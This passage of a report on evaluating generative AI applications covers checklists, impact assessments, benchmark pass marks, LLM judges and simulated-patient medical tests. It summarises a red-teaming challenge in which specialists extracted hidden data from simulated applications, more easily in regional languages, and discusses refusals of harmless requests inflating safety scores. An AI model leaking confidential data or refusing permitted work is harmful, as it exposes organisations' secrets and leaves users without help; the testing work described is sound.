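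Accountability has 57 questions, while contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge a decision, has four. This is because many of the accountability questions are about how a company manages AI in general, and few of the original frameworks covered contestability. A team that judged importance by the number of questions would spend most of its time on management procedures and very little on whether a patient could dispute the chatbot's advice.

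Lee and colleagues tried the question bank on eight research projects in 2023. In the first round, an assessor had about 80 minutes with each team and chose three to five questions per principle, which left between two and just over three minutes per question. The highest risks they found were in accountability, mainly because teams had not documented who was responsible for what. The leader of a drug-discovery project realised that agreements with outside universities might affect who owned certain chemical formulas. This is the main example of a risk that a team had overlooked, and it is a risk to the business rather than a harm to people. Participants found the number of questions excessive at times and thought a subset would be enough for lower-risk systems.

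A second case study involved 28 companies and produced a 42-question version for investors. Neither study had a comparison group, so teams might have noticed just as much in an ordinary 80-minute conversation with an experienced assessor, without the questions.

Other checklists are mainly for keeping a record. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) has a documentation checklist for each of six stages, from formulating the problem to monitoring the finished model. The first checklist includes naming the person responsible for the playbook and listing specific uses the team does not intend, such as, for the retailer, comparing job applicants. Smith and colleagues deliberately avoid judging what is right or wrong, so they give no rule for stopping a project.

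### Impact assessment templates

In an impact assessment, the team itself has to write down the harms. According to *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a typical template includes information about the system, the risks the team has identified, measures to reduce them, and a summary. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025; "RAI" stands for responsible AI) reproduces part of Microsoft's template, which has a table for each of several fairness goals. The team names the people affected, picks the demographic groups that need particular attention, and explains how each group might be affected.

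For the symptom chatbot, one row under "quality of service" might list patients who speak little English, who may describe chest pain vaguely and be told to stay at home. Such a row is more useful than a "Yes" ticked next to a question about bias, because a tester can write test prompts from it the same afternoon. But the row is written only if somebody thinks of those patients. If the team decides that a goal does not apply, it writes "N/A" and goes to the next goal.

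### What practitioners wanted from checklists

Much of the research on AI checklists goes back to a study that predates the current generation of chatbots. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, first in 14 interviews and then in two rounds of workshops. Workshop participants marked which items on a draft checklist would be easy or hard to carry out and suggested changes.

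Participants described fairness work as improvised and dependent on a few passionate individuals. They thought a checklist could give those people some official backing if it fitted how their teams already worked and the organisation supported it. The study is good evidence of what practitioners wanted in 2020, but it did not measure whether the checklist made any product fairer.

Madaio and colleagues also looked at checklists in aviation and medicine. Checklists were already widespread in aviation in the 1980s, when a series of airliner crashes that they attribute to checklist misuse led to research on how pilots used them. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or ran several together, and so missed critical actions. Airlines often took their checklists from the manufacturer and seldom adapted them. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Early studies of medical checklists reported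 successes, but later work found that the results depended heavily on motivation, workflow and hospital culture.

The comparison with surgery is only partly helpful. A surgical team can check whether it has the right patient and agree on the answer, but people disagree about whether a chatbot treats patients fairly, and no single action settles the question. Madaio and colleagues consider structural engineering a better model, because engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed risks that nobody could list beforehand.

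In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how 13 practitioners from seven organisations would adapt the 2020 checklist to their own products. The practitioners had to negotiate what the items meant and who was responsible for them. Their colleagues and employers tended to undervalue this work, although it could help a team agree on what they meant by fairness. Adapting a form can also introduce mistakes. The study describes a team that shortened a documentation template for one dataset and reused it for another that seemed similar, but the missing sections turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset.

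### What happens inside organisations

Nahar and colleagues studied how such forms were used at a technology organisation that was keen for them to work and had templates, training and a governance team that coached people through the process. Over several months in 2023, they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions, and interviewed data scientists and members of the governance team.

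Most data scientists ignored the templates. One filled in a design form but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team completed its assessment afterwards, solely to show clients it had complied. When asked directly about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended.

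The researchers observed only one organisation and relied on notes because they were not allowed to record. Their observations also predate most companies' use of generative AI. Still, they are more informative than a survey asking managers whether they have a process, because this organisation could truthfully have answered yes.

Interviews elsewhere suggest that ethics work often depends on some other obligation. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), which drew on interviews with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, found that practitioners often attached fairness work to privacy assessments. This is practical because privacy reviews already have staff and deadlines, but it could leave gaps. An application that handles no personal data, such as the marketing assistant, might never reach the review where someone would notice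 that its advertising demeans some readers.

The number of organisations that assess generative applications before release is much less certain. Lee and colleagues cite a report in which only 10% of the companies surveyed had publicly announced a responsible AI policy. This figure is a poor substitute for a count of assessments, because a company can have a policy and assess nothing, or assess its products carefully without announcing a policy. The interview studies cannot provide a count either, because most of their participants already cared enough about the subject to talk to researchers.

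### Do vivid stories help?

The same problem affects tests of the tools. People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI are likely to take the exercise seriously, whichever form they are given. Nahar and colleagues therefore advertised their experiment as a study of machine-learning evaluation in general and screened out applicants with a strong interest in ethics. Of the 29 practitioners they recruited, they still later judged five to be committed advocates.

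Each participant filled in two fairness sections from Microsoft's guide for a project of their own. Everyone did the first without help. For the second, some received two plain stories about harm their system might cause, which a language model had written from a single prompt. The others received two "sticky" stories, which a more elaborate program had generated and selected to be concrete, surprising and severe. In one such story, an AI system for scheduling maintenance keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

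| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first section, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Plain stories made almost no difference. Some participants skimmed them, and one wanted to copy a story straight into the form. Participants given sticky stories spent twice as long on the second section as the other group and added about one more new category of harm each. One code-generation engineer who had dismissed the whole subject came to accept that a system could work badly for programmers whose code was not in English.

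The extra time is weak evidence because it includes time spent reading the stories. Participants could request more stories, and one spent 31 minutes going through five. The number of categories is a better measure, but nobody checked whether the added harms were likely or serious. The stories were also chosen for their severity, which could make a dramatic but unlikely accident seem more urgent to a team than a common, less dramatic one. A language model judged 89% of the sticky stories relevant to the application, compared with 98% of the plain ones.

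Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or adding safety checks, while the three who had read plain ones reported little change. This is only weak evidence that the effect lasts, because few people replied and the researchers did not check what they had done.

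### AI help in finding harms

*RiskLens* (2026) describes four research tools that use language models or databases to suggest harms. AHA! writes examples of how a system's failures might affect different people, and ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the AI Act's risk levels. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble the application a developer is building, and lets the developer edit a generated list of uses, people affected and harms.

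Tools like these mostly support individuals, although assessments are usually better when done by teams. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested an assistant for groups. They ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an application and ways to reduce the risks. Half of the workshops had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which offered hints on request, grouped ideas and looked up real incidents. Some groups considered a companion chatbot for emotional support, and others considered a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant.

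Groups with the assistant produced 48% more ideas about the companion chatbot. Most of the increase was in benefits (68 compared with 29) and mitigations (78 compared with 54). They listed only 20% more risks (96 compared with 80), although risks matter most in a risk assessment. Raters found these risks slightly more plausible (3.86 compared with 3.56 on a five-point scale) and slightly more severe.

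For the kidney system, groups with the assistant listed 46 risks and groups without it listed 42. Raters judged the risks more specific to the application and the mitigations slightly more effective, but quality was mostly no better. The paper reports 22% more ideas overall for this application, but the counts in its results table add up to 138 with the assistant and 98 without, a 41% increase. The 22% matches the increase in benefits alone.

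These results are weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. Each of the ten workshops had one group and covered a different combination of application, brainstorming method and assistance, so a single talkative group could have shifted a result considerably. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and used AI often. They could probably judge a companion chatbot well enough, but they were not required to know about transplants.

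The researchers also noticed that people tended to raise long-term and social consequences, while the assistant mostly suggested failures of the model. A team that relied on the assistant might therefore list more risks but still miss those consequences. Participants were less critical of its suggestions when time was short, which is when many of them used it.

People who had used the assistant felt less anxious about the companion chatbot and were more comfortable recommending it to friends or family (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97). Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement but give it too little attention. It may be an improvement if the participants had understood the risks and found good ways to reduce them. But nobody had changed or tested the chatbot, and an exercise meant to find danger should not make people trust a product merely because they have filled a board with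 mitigations.

### Box-ticking and the case for a cheap screen

The main objection to all these tools is that the people who answer the questions usually want to release the product. They can tick "Yes" without evidence, and they will not report a harm that neither they nor the form's designers thought of. Ning and colleagues concede that "checklist ethics is especially notorious for undermining thorough ethical reflection". Honest answers also go out of date. The people running the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa could truthfully have reported that humans had written every reply before its operator added generative AI.

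Defenders of questionnaires can reply that a screen only needs to send the right applications for closer review, not find every harm. Suppose an organisation has 100 applications, of which 10 could do serious damage. A screen that flags nine of those and 20 of the harmless ones leads to 29 reviews instead of 100, and misses one dangerous application. That would be a good result for a form that takes half an hour. But if careless answers mean that the screen flags only five of the dangerous applications, the other five go through without closer review, and their completed forms give managers false reassurance.

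It is not known which of these is closer to the truth for a real screening process. To find out, an organisation would have to review some of the applications that passed as well as those that were flagged, and compare the results. Otherwise it would discover the risky applications it had missed only when they caused accidents.

On the evidence so far, a short screen is reasonable when it leads to a conversation with somebody outside the team. URMC describes its form as a way to start such a conversation and gives a contact address for people who can help. Nahar and colleagues' observations are a serious warning, though, because the organisation they studied also had experts available and most of its data scientists still did the minimum. A long questionnaire seems unlikely to solve this, since it gives unwilling people more boxes to tick.

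Some designers try to make the answers harder to fake. *Towards Trusted AI*, by Wirth, Maftei and colleagues, proposes a five-phase process with measurable indicators at each stage, partly to keep ethics from becoming a box-ticking exercise. The investor version of the Question Bank pairs questions with metrics, such as the percentage of a company's AI roles that are defined or the number of incidents it has reported externally. Numbers are easier to check than a "Yes", but they can also mislead, since a company may report no incidents because it is very safe or because it fails to notice them.

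A simpler improvement is to require a document for each critical answer and have somebody outside the team read it. This matters because URMC's starred safety question is whether there is a *plan* to assess the system's safety formally, so the health service could truthfully answer "Yes" before anyone had tested the chatbot.

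## Testing outputs against written rules

Once a team has listed the ways its application could do harm, it can test the application's outputs to check whether those harms occur. The result is usually a score, such as 97% safe, which the team can compare with its pass mark. How much the score means depends on where the prompts came from, how many there were, and who graded the answers.

### The procedure in Singapore's Starter Kit

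IMDA published version 1.0 of its Starter Kit in January 2026. Its procedure has three steps:

1. The team decides which of the kit's five risks, such as inaccuracy and data leakage, matter for its application, how thoroughly to test each one, and what the pass marks will be.
2. It tests the whole application, and then its components.
3. It analyses the failures and decides whether to release the application or fix it and test again.

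In a whole-application test, testers keep all the filters and standing instructions in place and look only at the answers, as a user would. In a component test, they run one part on its own, or switch it off and see what changes. This helps them find the cause of a bad answer. It can also expose a fault behind a good one, because an application sometimes answers correctly even though its search component fetched the wrong documents.

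Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), the testing firm SoftServe first compared the application's final output with a medical expert's. It then checked the key facts the model had extracted from the reports, and ran those facts through the decision tree behind the standard medical guideline. If a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could see whether the error came from extracting the facts or from applying the guideline.

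Each risk needs a different kind of test. For inaccuracy, IMDA suggests splitting long answers into separate claims and calculating two figures:

precision = accurate claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

completeness = accurate claims in the answer / all claims in the reference answer

Suppose the retailer's marketing-copy assistant makes eight claims about a sofa, seven of them accurate, and the reference description contains ten. Precision is 88% (seven of eight) and completeness is 70% (seven of ten). The retailer would mind the one invented claim more than the three missing ones. For the symptom chatbot, an omission could be worse. Advice to rest and drink water may be accurate but leave out the warning to call an ambulance if the pain spreads. Both figures give every claim equal weight, so an expert has to decide which omissions make an answer unacceptable.

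To test for bias, a team can compare results between groups, or change one detail in a prompt, such as the patient's age, and see whether the advice changes. The team also measures how often and how easily users can get the application to produce undesirable content or leak data. It should also measure how often the application refuses harmless requests, because refusals raise many safety scores. Goh and colleagues use refusals as a practical proxy for safety. Their test prompts include a question about whether it is all right to take a painkiller with an antihistamine. Most government chatbots should probably decline to answer that, but a symptom chatbot that declined every medical question would be useless and still get a perfect score.

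### Benchmarks and red-teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a measure of success and a way of grading the answers. IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A team can rerun the same prompts after every change to see whether the application has got worse. However, a benchmark covers only the failures its designers expected, and it usually consists of single questions, so it can miss failures that appear only later in a conversation.

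Red-teamers adapt to what the application does. They may search freely for problems or concentrate on one kind of harm. A good team includes both subject experts and people who understand AI. Some organisations also use programs that write prompts, score the answers and try again. Red-teamers can also use ordinary prompts instead of hostile ones. In a 2024 exercise with nine Asian countries, IMDA found that culturally biased answers were fairly common in everyday use too.

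Red-teaming results are hard to turn into a failure rate. If testers search for a week and find twelve ways to make the symptom chatbot give dangerous advice, the health service knows that at least twelve exist, but not how often patients will come across them.

Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge on data leakage shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. More than 80 specialists from 14 countries, working in AI, security, linguistics and other fields, had three hours to extract hidden information from seven simulated applications. They attacked each application in English and in a language of their own region. Every specialist succeeded at least once in each language, but only six solved all the challenges in both, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026).

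The organisers sorted the successful techniques into four groups. The success rate per attempt was higher in the regional languages than in English for three groups, by 1, 11 and 31 percentage points, and lower for the fourth, at 26% compared with 38%. Overall, protection was weaker in the regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, describes a participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to break into an application in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This example involves only one participant and one application, and is presumably an extreme case.

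The applications were simulations built on two fairly small open models, and some had weak protection, so these rates don't measure how often commercial products leak data. Participants also tried both versions of each challenge, so practice in one language may have helped them in the other.

Identical prompts caused data leaks in some runs but not in others. If a prompt causes a leak in 20% of runs, a team that tries it once will miss the problem 80% of the time, and a team that tries it ten times will still miss it 11% of the time. A team that tests each prompt once, and only in English, could easily release an application that leaks.

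### Who grades the answers

A short program can grade some answers, for example by checking that every price in the retailer's draft also appears on the product sheet. It would be unreliable at detecting whether a sentence about a mattress implies a health benefit, so the retailer needs a person or an LLM judge for that rule.

LLM judges are popular because they can grade thousands of answers quickly. IMDA warns that they can be inconsistent between runs, be biased toward longer answers, and have the same weaknesses as the application they are grading. It recommends that human experts check a sample of the judges' decisions.

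In a joint exercise, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea measured how often an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 660 runs in which three models carried out office and customer-service tasks involving sensitive data. A fourth model judged whether each run had met a list of conditions, and people checked 10% of the runs. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 6% of decisions about correctness in Singapore's runs and 7% in South Korea's, and on 18% of decisions about safety in both.

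The 18% safety figure is worrying because the testers had made the judge's job as easy as they could. They used narrow yes-or-no conditions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), rather than general ones about sensitive information. A common mistake was to count reading sensitive data as a leak even when the model disclosed nothing. The figure is rough, though, because each institute checked only about 33 runs. It also comes from agents handling company data, and a judge that looks for rude language in marketing copy may do much better.

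The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. If p is the true share of unsafe answers, m the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured unsafe share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

In a test with 1,600 prompts and a pass mark of 95%, an application that gives 128 unsafe answers (8%) should fail. But if the judge misses 40% of them and makes no other mistakes, it flags only 77, and the application passes with 95.2%. A perfectly safe application would fail if the judge wrongly flagged 6% of its answers.

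To correct for safe answers that were flagged and unsafe answers that passed, reviewers need to read the flagged answers and a random sample of the passed ones. If they read 200 of 1,520 passed answers and find four unsafe ones, the whole group probably contains about 30, which is enough to change a close result. Teams will be tempted to skip this sample because most passed answers are fine.

### Setting a pass mark

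IMDA rejects a universal baseline because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. Even if everybody agreed on the acceptable risk, a universal baseline would mean little without a universal test, because a score of 95% on easy prompts is worse than 90% on very hard ones.

Each organisation sets its own pass marks before testing, but it may revise them afterwards if it has evidence and documents the change. It might raise a mark because the failures were worse than expected, or lower it because a later safeguard would catch them. Lowering a mark is risky because a team with a release date can nearly always find a safeguard to justify it, so somebody outside the team should have to approve the change.

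Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's public sector, shows how a pass mark works. According to IMDA, it has 1,600 prompts on security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content, and by default an application passes if at least 95% of its responses are safe. Agencies can change the pass mark to suit their application. GovTech, the government technology agency, built Litmus after a pilot in which Goh and colleagues tested two chatbots intended for the public. GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* page still labelled it a proof of concept in May 2025.

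GovTech reasons that most users are harmless, a few will try something clever, and no application can resist every determined attacker. That is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. But a 95% pass mark allows 80 unsafe answers out of 1,600, wherever they occur. If 100 of the prompts were about medicine and all 80 unsafe answers were among them, the application would still pass despite answering 80% of the medical prompts unsafely.

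Litmus therefore has a second rule that any single high-stakes failure, such as harmful specialised advice, must be investigated and dealt with, whatever the overall score. IMDA calls such absolute limits "hard gates". It recommends a limit of zero for illegal content and for high-stakes topics such as self-harm, and says that regulations may set others.

Hard gates are necessary, but the more prompts a team tests, the more likely it is to fail its own gate. An application that fails on one prompt in a thousand has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 prompts without a failure, but only about a 20% chance of getting through 1,600. A rule of "no failures" should therefore also state the minimum number of prompts, or a team could meet it by testing less.

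Where no absolute limit makes sense, a team can require the application to do at least as well as the person who used to do the job, a competing product, its own previous version, or the underlying model without the deployer's additions. The comparison with people is the most informative because it addresses whether the application makes anyone worse off. A previous version is a convenient standard but may have been poor.

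Small tests can miss real differences between versions. If the rate of unsafe answers rises from 1% in the old version to 2% in the new one, a team needs about 2,300 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. It needs somewhat fewer if it can compare both versions' answers to the same prompts. With 200 prompts, it will often conclude that the new version is no worse.

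Rankings have the same problem. GovTech Singapore's *Responsible AI Bench* scores models on 50 hostile prompts in four Singaporean settings. On one measure, the lowest refusal rate in the top third is 88% and the highest in the bottom third is 84%. That gap is two answers out of 50, or only eight out of 200 if every prompt ran in all four settings. A place in the top third is also weak evidence that a model is good enough, and 88% would be well short of Litmus's default mark, although the prompts differ.

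Some testers avoid using a single pass/fail threshold. Tech Edt's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a method that rates each quality on five levels. This better reflects that results such as 94.9% and 95.1% are practically the same, though someone still has to decide which level is good enough for release.

### What a clean test can show

The earlier formula for the chance that n independent trials all succeed, (1 − p)ⁿ, also works in reverse. To find the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set the chance to 5%:

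(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 similar uses |
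|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 190 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A perfect score on all 1,600 prompts would therefore be compatible with about 190 failures in 100,000 similar uses. That rate would be excellent for the marketing-copy assistant, but alarming for a symptom chatbot if the failures were missed heart attacks. Passing all of the 30,000 prompts mentioned earlier would show that the chatbot's failure rate is below one in 10,000. If it fails one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the health service needs 47,000 prompts to show the same rate.

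Grading 30,000 answers by hand at one minute each takes 500 hours, which is more than an ordinary budget allows. An LLM judge would be much faster, but it can miss unsafe answers. If it misses 20% of them and finds none in n prompts, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers is 3/(0.8n) instead of 3/n. For 1,600 prompts, the bound rises from 0.19% to 0.23%.

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't. In GovTech's pilot, Goh and colleagues used 1,600 basic prompts and another 33,600 that they made by putting the basic ones into templates. That is an average of 21 variants of each basic prompt. If an application handles one variant well, it will probably handle many of the others well too, so the extra variants give less information than new prompts would. A standard correction gives the number of independent prompts to which they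 are roughly equivalent:

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of variants per prompt, and ρ measures how similarly the application handles them, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (identical results). With ρ at 0.5, the 33,600 prompts give about as much information as 3,050 independent ones. If none of them produced a failure, that would support a failure rate below about one in 1,000, rather than the one in 10,000 that 33,600 independent prompts would support. Goh and colleagues do not claim the lower rate. They used the variants to see how the chatbots coped with harder prompts, and variants suit that purpose well.

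Running the same prompt many times shows how much the answers to that prompt vary, but not how the application handles prompts the team never thought of. A prompt loses much of its value as a test after developers have used it to fix a fault. The application may now handle that prompt and still fail on a slightly different one, so the team needs new prompts for the next round of testing.

Unrepresentative prompts are a bigger problem than repeated ones, and no formula can correct for them. Litmus's prompts are meant to provoke bad answers. If 1% of conversations contain such prompts and 5% of those get an unsafe answer, these prompts will produce 50 unsafe answers in 100,000 conversations. The test provides almost no evidence about the other 99,000. For the symptom chatbot, the patient most at risk may be a polite person who describes chest pain as "a bit of tightness", and a test made up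 of hostile prompts would not include such a patient.

The health service could collect realistic prompts from recorded calls to its nurses, with the patients' details removed. It would then have to weight the results by how common each kind of call is, or include extra emergencies and report them separately. The second approach is probably better, since emergencies are rare but account for most of the possible harm.

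### How companies tested in the Assurance Pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, shows how much organisations manage to test in practice. The 17 deployers and their testers came from Singapore and eight other places. Nearly all the applications were already in use, at least by a limited group. Twelve were for staff and five for customers or the public. In 12 of the 17, a person was involved before the output took effect. The applications included a bank's email generator, an airport chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and a coding assistant. According to AI Verify Foundation, most deployers were mainly worried about inaccurate answers, breaches of their industry's rules, and unsafe content.

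The testers often combined methods. They simulated unusual situations for ten applications, ran tests written for the particular use on nine, red-teamed seven and ran standard benchmarks on five. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most used a few hundred test cases. Under the rule of three, a failure rate of up to about 1% is still plausible after 300 tests without a failure.

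That is enough for many internal tools, especially if an employee reads the output, but not for an application where one failure in a hundred could injure someone. Large tests are possible. Two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands of test cases, using programs to write most of the prompts.

Finding good test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Hospitals and banks had real records but could not always share them, and an expert often had to add the correct answers first. Experts also had to choose the risks, check the judges and interpret the results. AI Verify Foundation thinks organisations underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes.

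The pilot is good evidence of what testing involves but very weak evidence of how well it works, because the organisers deliberately did not ask to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to join, but it means nobody can tell from the report how many of the applications had serious faults, whether more expensive tests found more of them, or whether the tests predicted what happened later. The participants were also volunteers who took testing seriously enough to spend time on it.

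The report is also the source of IMDA's mistaken estimate of 10,000 prompts, which comes from a guest article by an executive at the testing firm Guardrails AI.

### Shared benchmarks or tests for one application

Shared benchmarks save money and let outsiders compare products. They are also harder to rig, because the company selling the application did not write the questions. The case for them is strong for common risks such as hate speech, where companies do not each need to write their own prompts and most would write worse ones than a specialist group. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how a developer can run ready-made tests in Moonshot, the foundation's free toolkit, and get a grade from A to E. But the developer chooses how many prompts to run, so an A from a short test is weaker evidence than an A from a long one.

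Shared benchmarks stop being useful when the risk depends on the details of the application. IMDA recommends no public benchmark for biased decisions or data leakage, because organisations differ in what they consider fair and what they need to keep confidential. Public question sets exist for medicine and law, but they do not cover a particular health service's rules about when to send an ambulance. What counts as undesirable content also varies by culture. In January 2026, the benchmark IMDA recommended for Western countries was available, but its equivalents for Singapore and South-East Asia were still in development.

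Goh and colleagues add that a model's training data may include public test questions. The model can then score well on the benchmark without being any safer with real users.

The British firm Advai used both approaches to test CheckMate, a volunteer-run service in Singapore that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages. Advai began with public benchmarks, including about 400 prompts from two of them, to get a quick picture of the service's weaknesses. Its testers then wrote 386 prompts about the kinds of scams and misinformation that the service receives. IMDA reports that these prompts were essential for finding vulnerabilities specific to CheckMate, but it does not say how many each set found, so it is unclear how much the second set added.

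People who write tests for one application often want it to pass, and they are likely to overlook the same problems in the test that they overlooked in the design. Outside testers help with this. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes an outside test for Singapore Airlines and argues that outsiders can find risks the company would miss. Even so, customers cannot use a test designed around one airline's documents to judge whether another airline's assistant is better.

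The same test can produce very different scores in different laboratories. In a joint exercise, institutes in Singapore and South Korea ran the same 11 scenarios on the same three models. The best model completed 39% of its runs fully correctly and safely in Singapore's set-up and 8% in South Korea's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software around the models. Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, which suggests that shared tests are better for comparing products within one laboratory than for setting a pass mark that applies everywhere.

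For most deployers, it is reasonable to use shared benchmarks for general risks and spend their own effort on the few failures that would be worst in their setting. The British government takes a similar approach in CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), which describes testing modules that teams choose from according to the type of system, its use and its risk. The retailer could do nearly all of its testing with ready-made prompts and a program that checks prices, but the health service would need its own prompts, and clinicians to write and grade many of them.

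## Medical applications tested with simulated patients and real users

A test that grades single answers cannot show whether a patient would have mentioned the key symptom or followed good advice. Medical researchers have several ways to study this. The cheapest use no real patients, and the most expensive take place in working clinics.

### From exam questions to live care

| Test | What it adds | Main costs |
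|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A check of medical knowledge | Very little, since the questions and answers already exist |
| Graded conversations | Advice in everyday language | Doctors' time to write the cases and grading rules |
| Simulated patients | A conversation in which the application has to ask for the facts | Computing, and checks on the simulated patient and the grader |
| Actors | Human emotion, hesitation and tone | Training and paying the actors, and experts to assess the conversations |
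| Members of the public with invented illnesses | Users who decide what to say and what to do with the advice | Recruitment, payment and ethics approval |
| Live care | Real illness, busy staff and real consequences | Months of work, follow-up of patients, and a risk of harm |

Language models' medical abilities were first tested with exams because exams were easy to run. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) reports that models' scores on questions from the US medical licensing exam rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023. The passing score for people is about 60%. But these questions leave out much of the work of a consultation, because the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in medical language.

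Medical training commonly uses actors to play patients. They make a conversation more lifelike, but they have learned the case and know which symptoms belong to it, which a frightened patient may not know.

### Grading conversations with rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known set of graded conversations. It contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation has a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and that a grader marks it as met or not met. The score is the points earned divided by the most an answer could earn.

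Suppose a patient tells the symptom chatbot about chest pain spreading to one arm. Doctors writing a rubric might give 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 4 for explaining why, 3 for plain language and 3 for saying what to do while waiting. They might take off 8 points for saying it is safe to wait if the pain eases. An answer that does all five things gets 12 points out of 20, or 60%. An answer that only says "call an ambulance now" gets 50%, although it is much safer. A health service that used rubrics would therefore still need hard gates for the dangerous criteria.

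GPT-4.1 graded the answers in the original HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that its judgements matched doctors' about as often as doctors' judgements matched each other. GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, also scored higher than answers written by physicians. However, worst-case performance was about a third lower than average performance, and the models were unreliable at the two skills a triage chatbot needs most, handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

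The latest version, *HealthBench Professional*, covers what clinicians ask ChatGPT about at work: patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. Long answers lose points because a model could otherwise meet more criteria by writing more. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone and 43.7 for physicians.

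OpenAI made both the product and the test, so a repeat by an outside group would be useful. But OpenAI deliberately chose examples that its own models found difficult, which probably lowered their scores. For the same reason, a score of 59.0 doesn't mean that the product fails in 41% of ordinary use. The result also has little bearing on the symptom chatbot, because a clinician who asks a question usually knows which facts to include.

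### How a simulated patient works

In a simulated-patient test, the application has to find the facts for itself. AgentClinic, a historical example from 2024, uses four language models, and each sees a different part of a case file:

1. Researchers turn an exam question or a hospital record into a case file. The patient model gets the symptoms and history, the measurement model gets the test results, and the moderator gets the correct diagnosis. The doctor model, which is the one under test, gets only its task.
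2. The doctor model questions the patient model and orders tests from the measurement model. It has 20 turns.
3. The doctor model names a diagnosis, and the moderator compares it with the correct one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, with 62.1% of diagnoses correct, compared with 52% for GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 25% when it had only 10 turns, probably because it had not collected enough information. Models' exam scores only weakly predicted how well they did in these conversations.

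The choice of patient model also seemed to affect the result. GPT-4 as the doctor got 52% right when GPT-4 played the patient and 46% when Mixtral, an open model, did. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so some of the gap may be chance. Still, the choice of patient model could determine whether an application near its pass mark passes or fails, even though real patients will never interact with that model. Difficult patients are also hard to simulate. When Schmidgall and colleagues told GPT-4 to act out a gender bias, it openly refused in 25 of 215 conversations.

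AgentClinic is still used to test newer models. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of open medical tests, includes it with the same 20-turn limit. Among newer simulations, *CP-Env* (2025) follows a patient through a whole course of hospital care instead of one consultation, and *VeriSim* (2026) adds "noise" to how patients communicate. The noise lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 16 percentage points for two open medical models with 70 billion parameters, and by 22 for the smaller BioMistral-7B. These are not leading models, and stronger ones may lose less accuracy. Human evaluators rated the noisy patients 4.05 out of 5 for realism.

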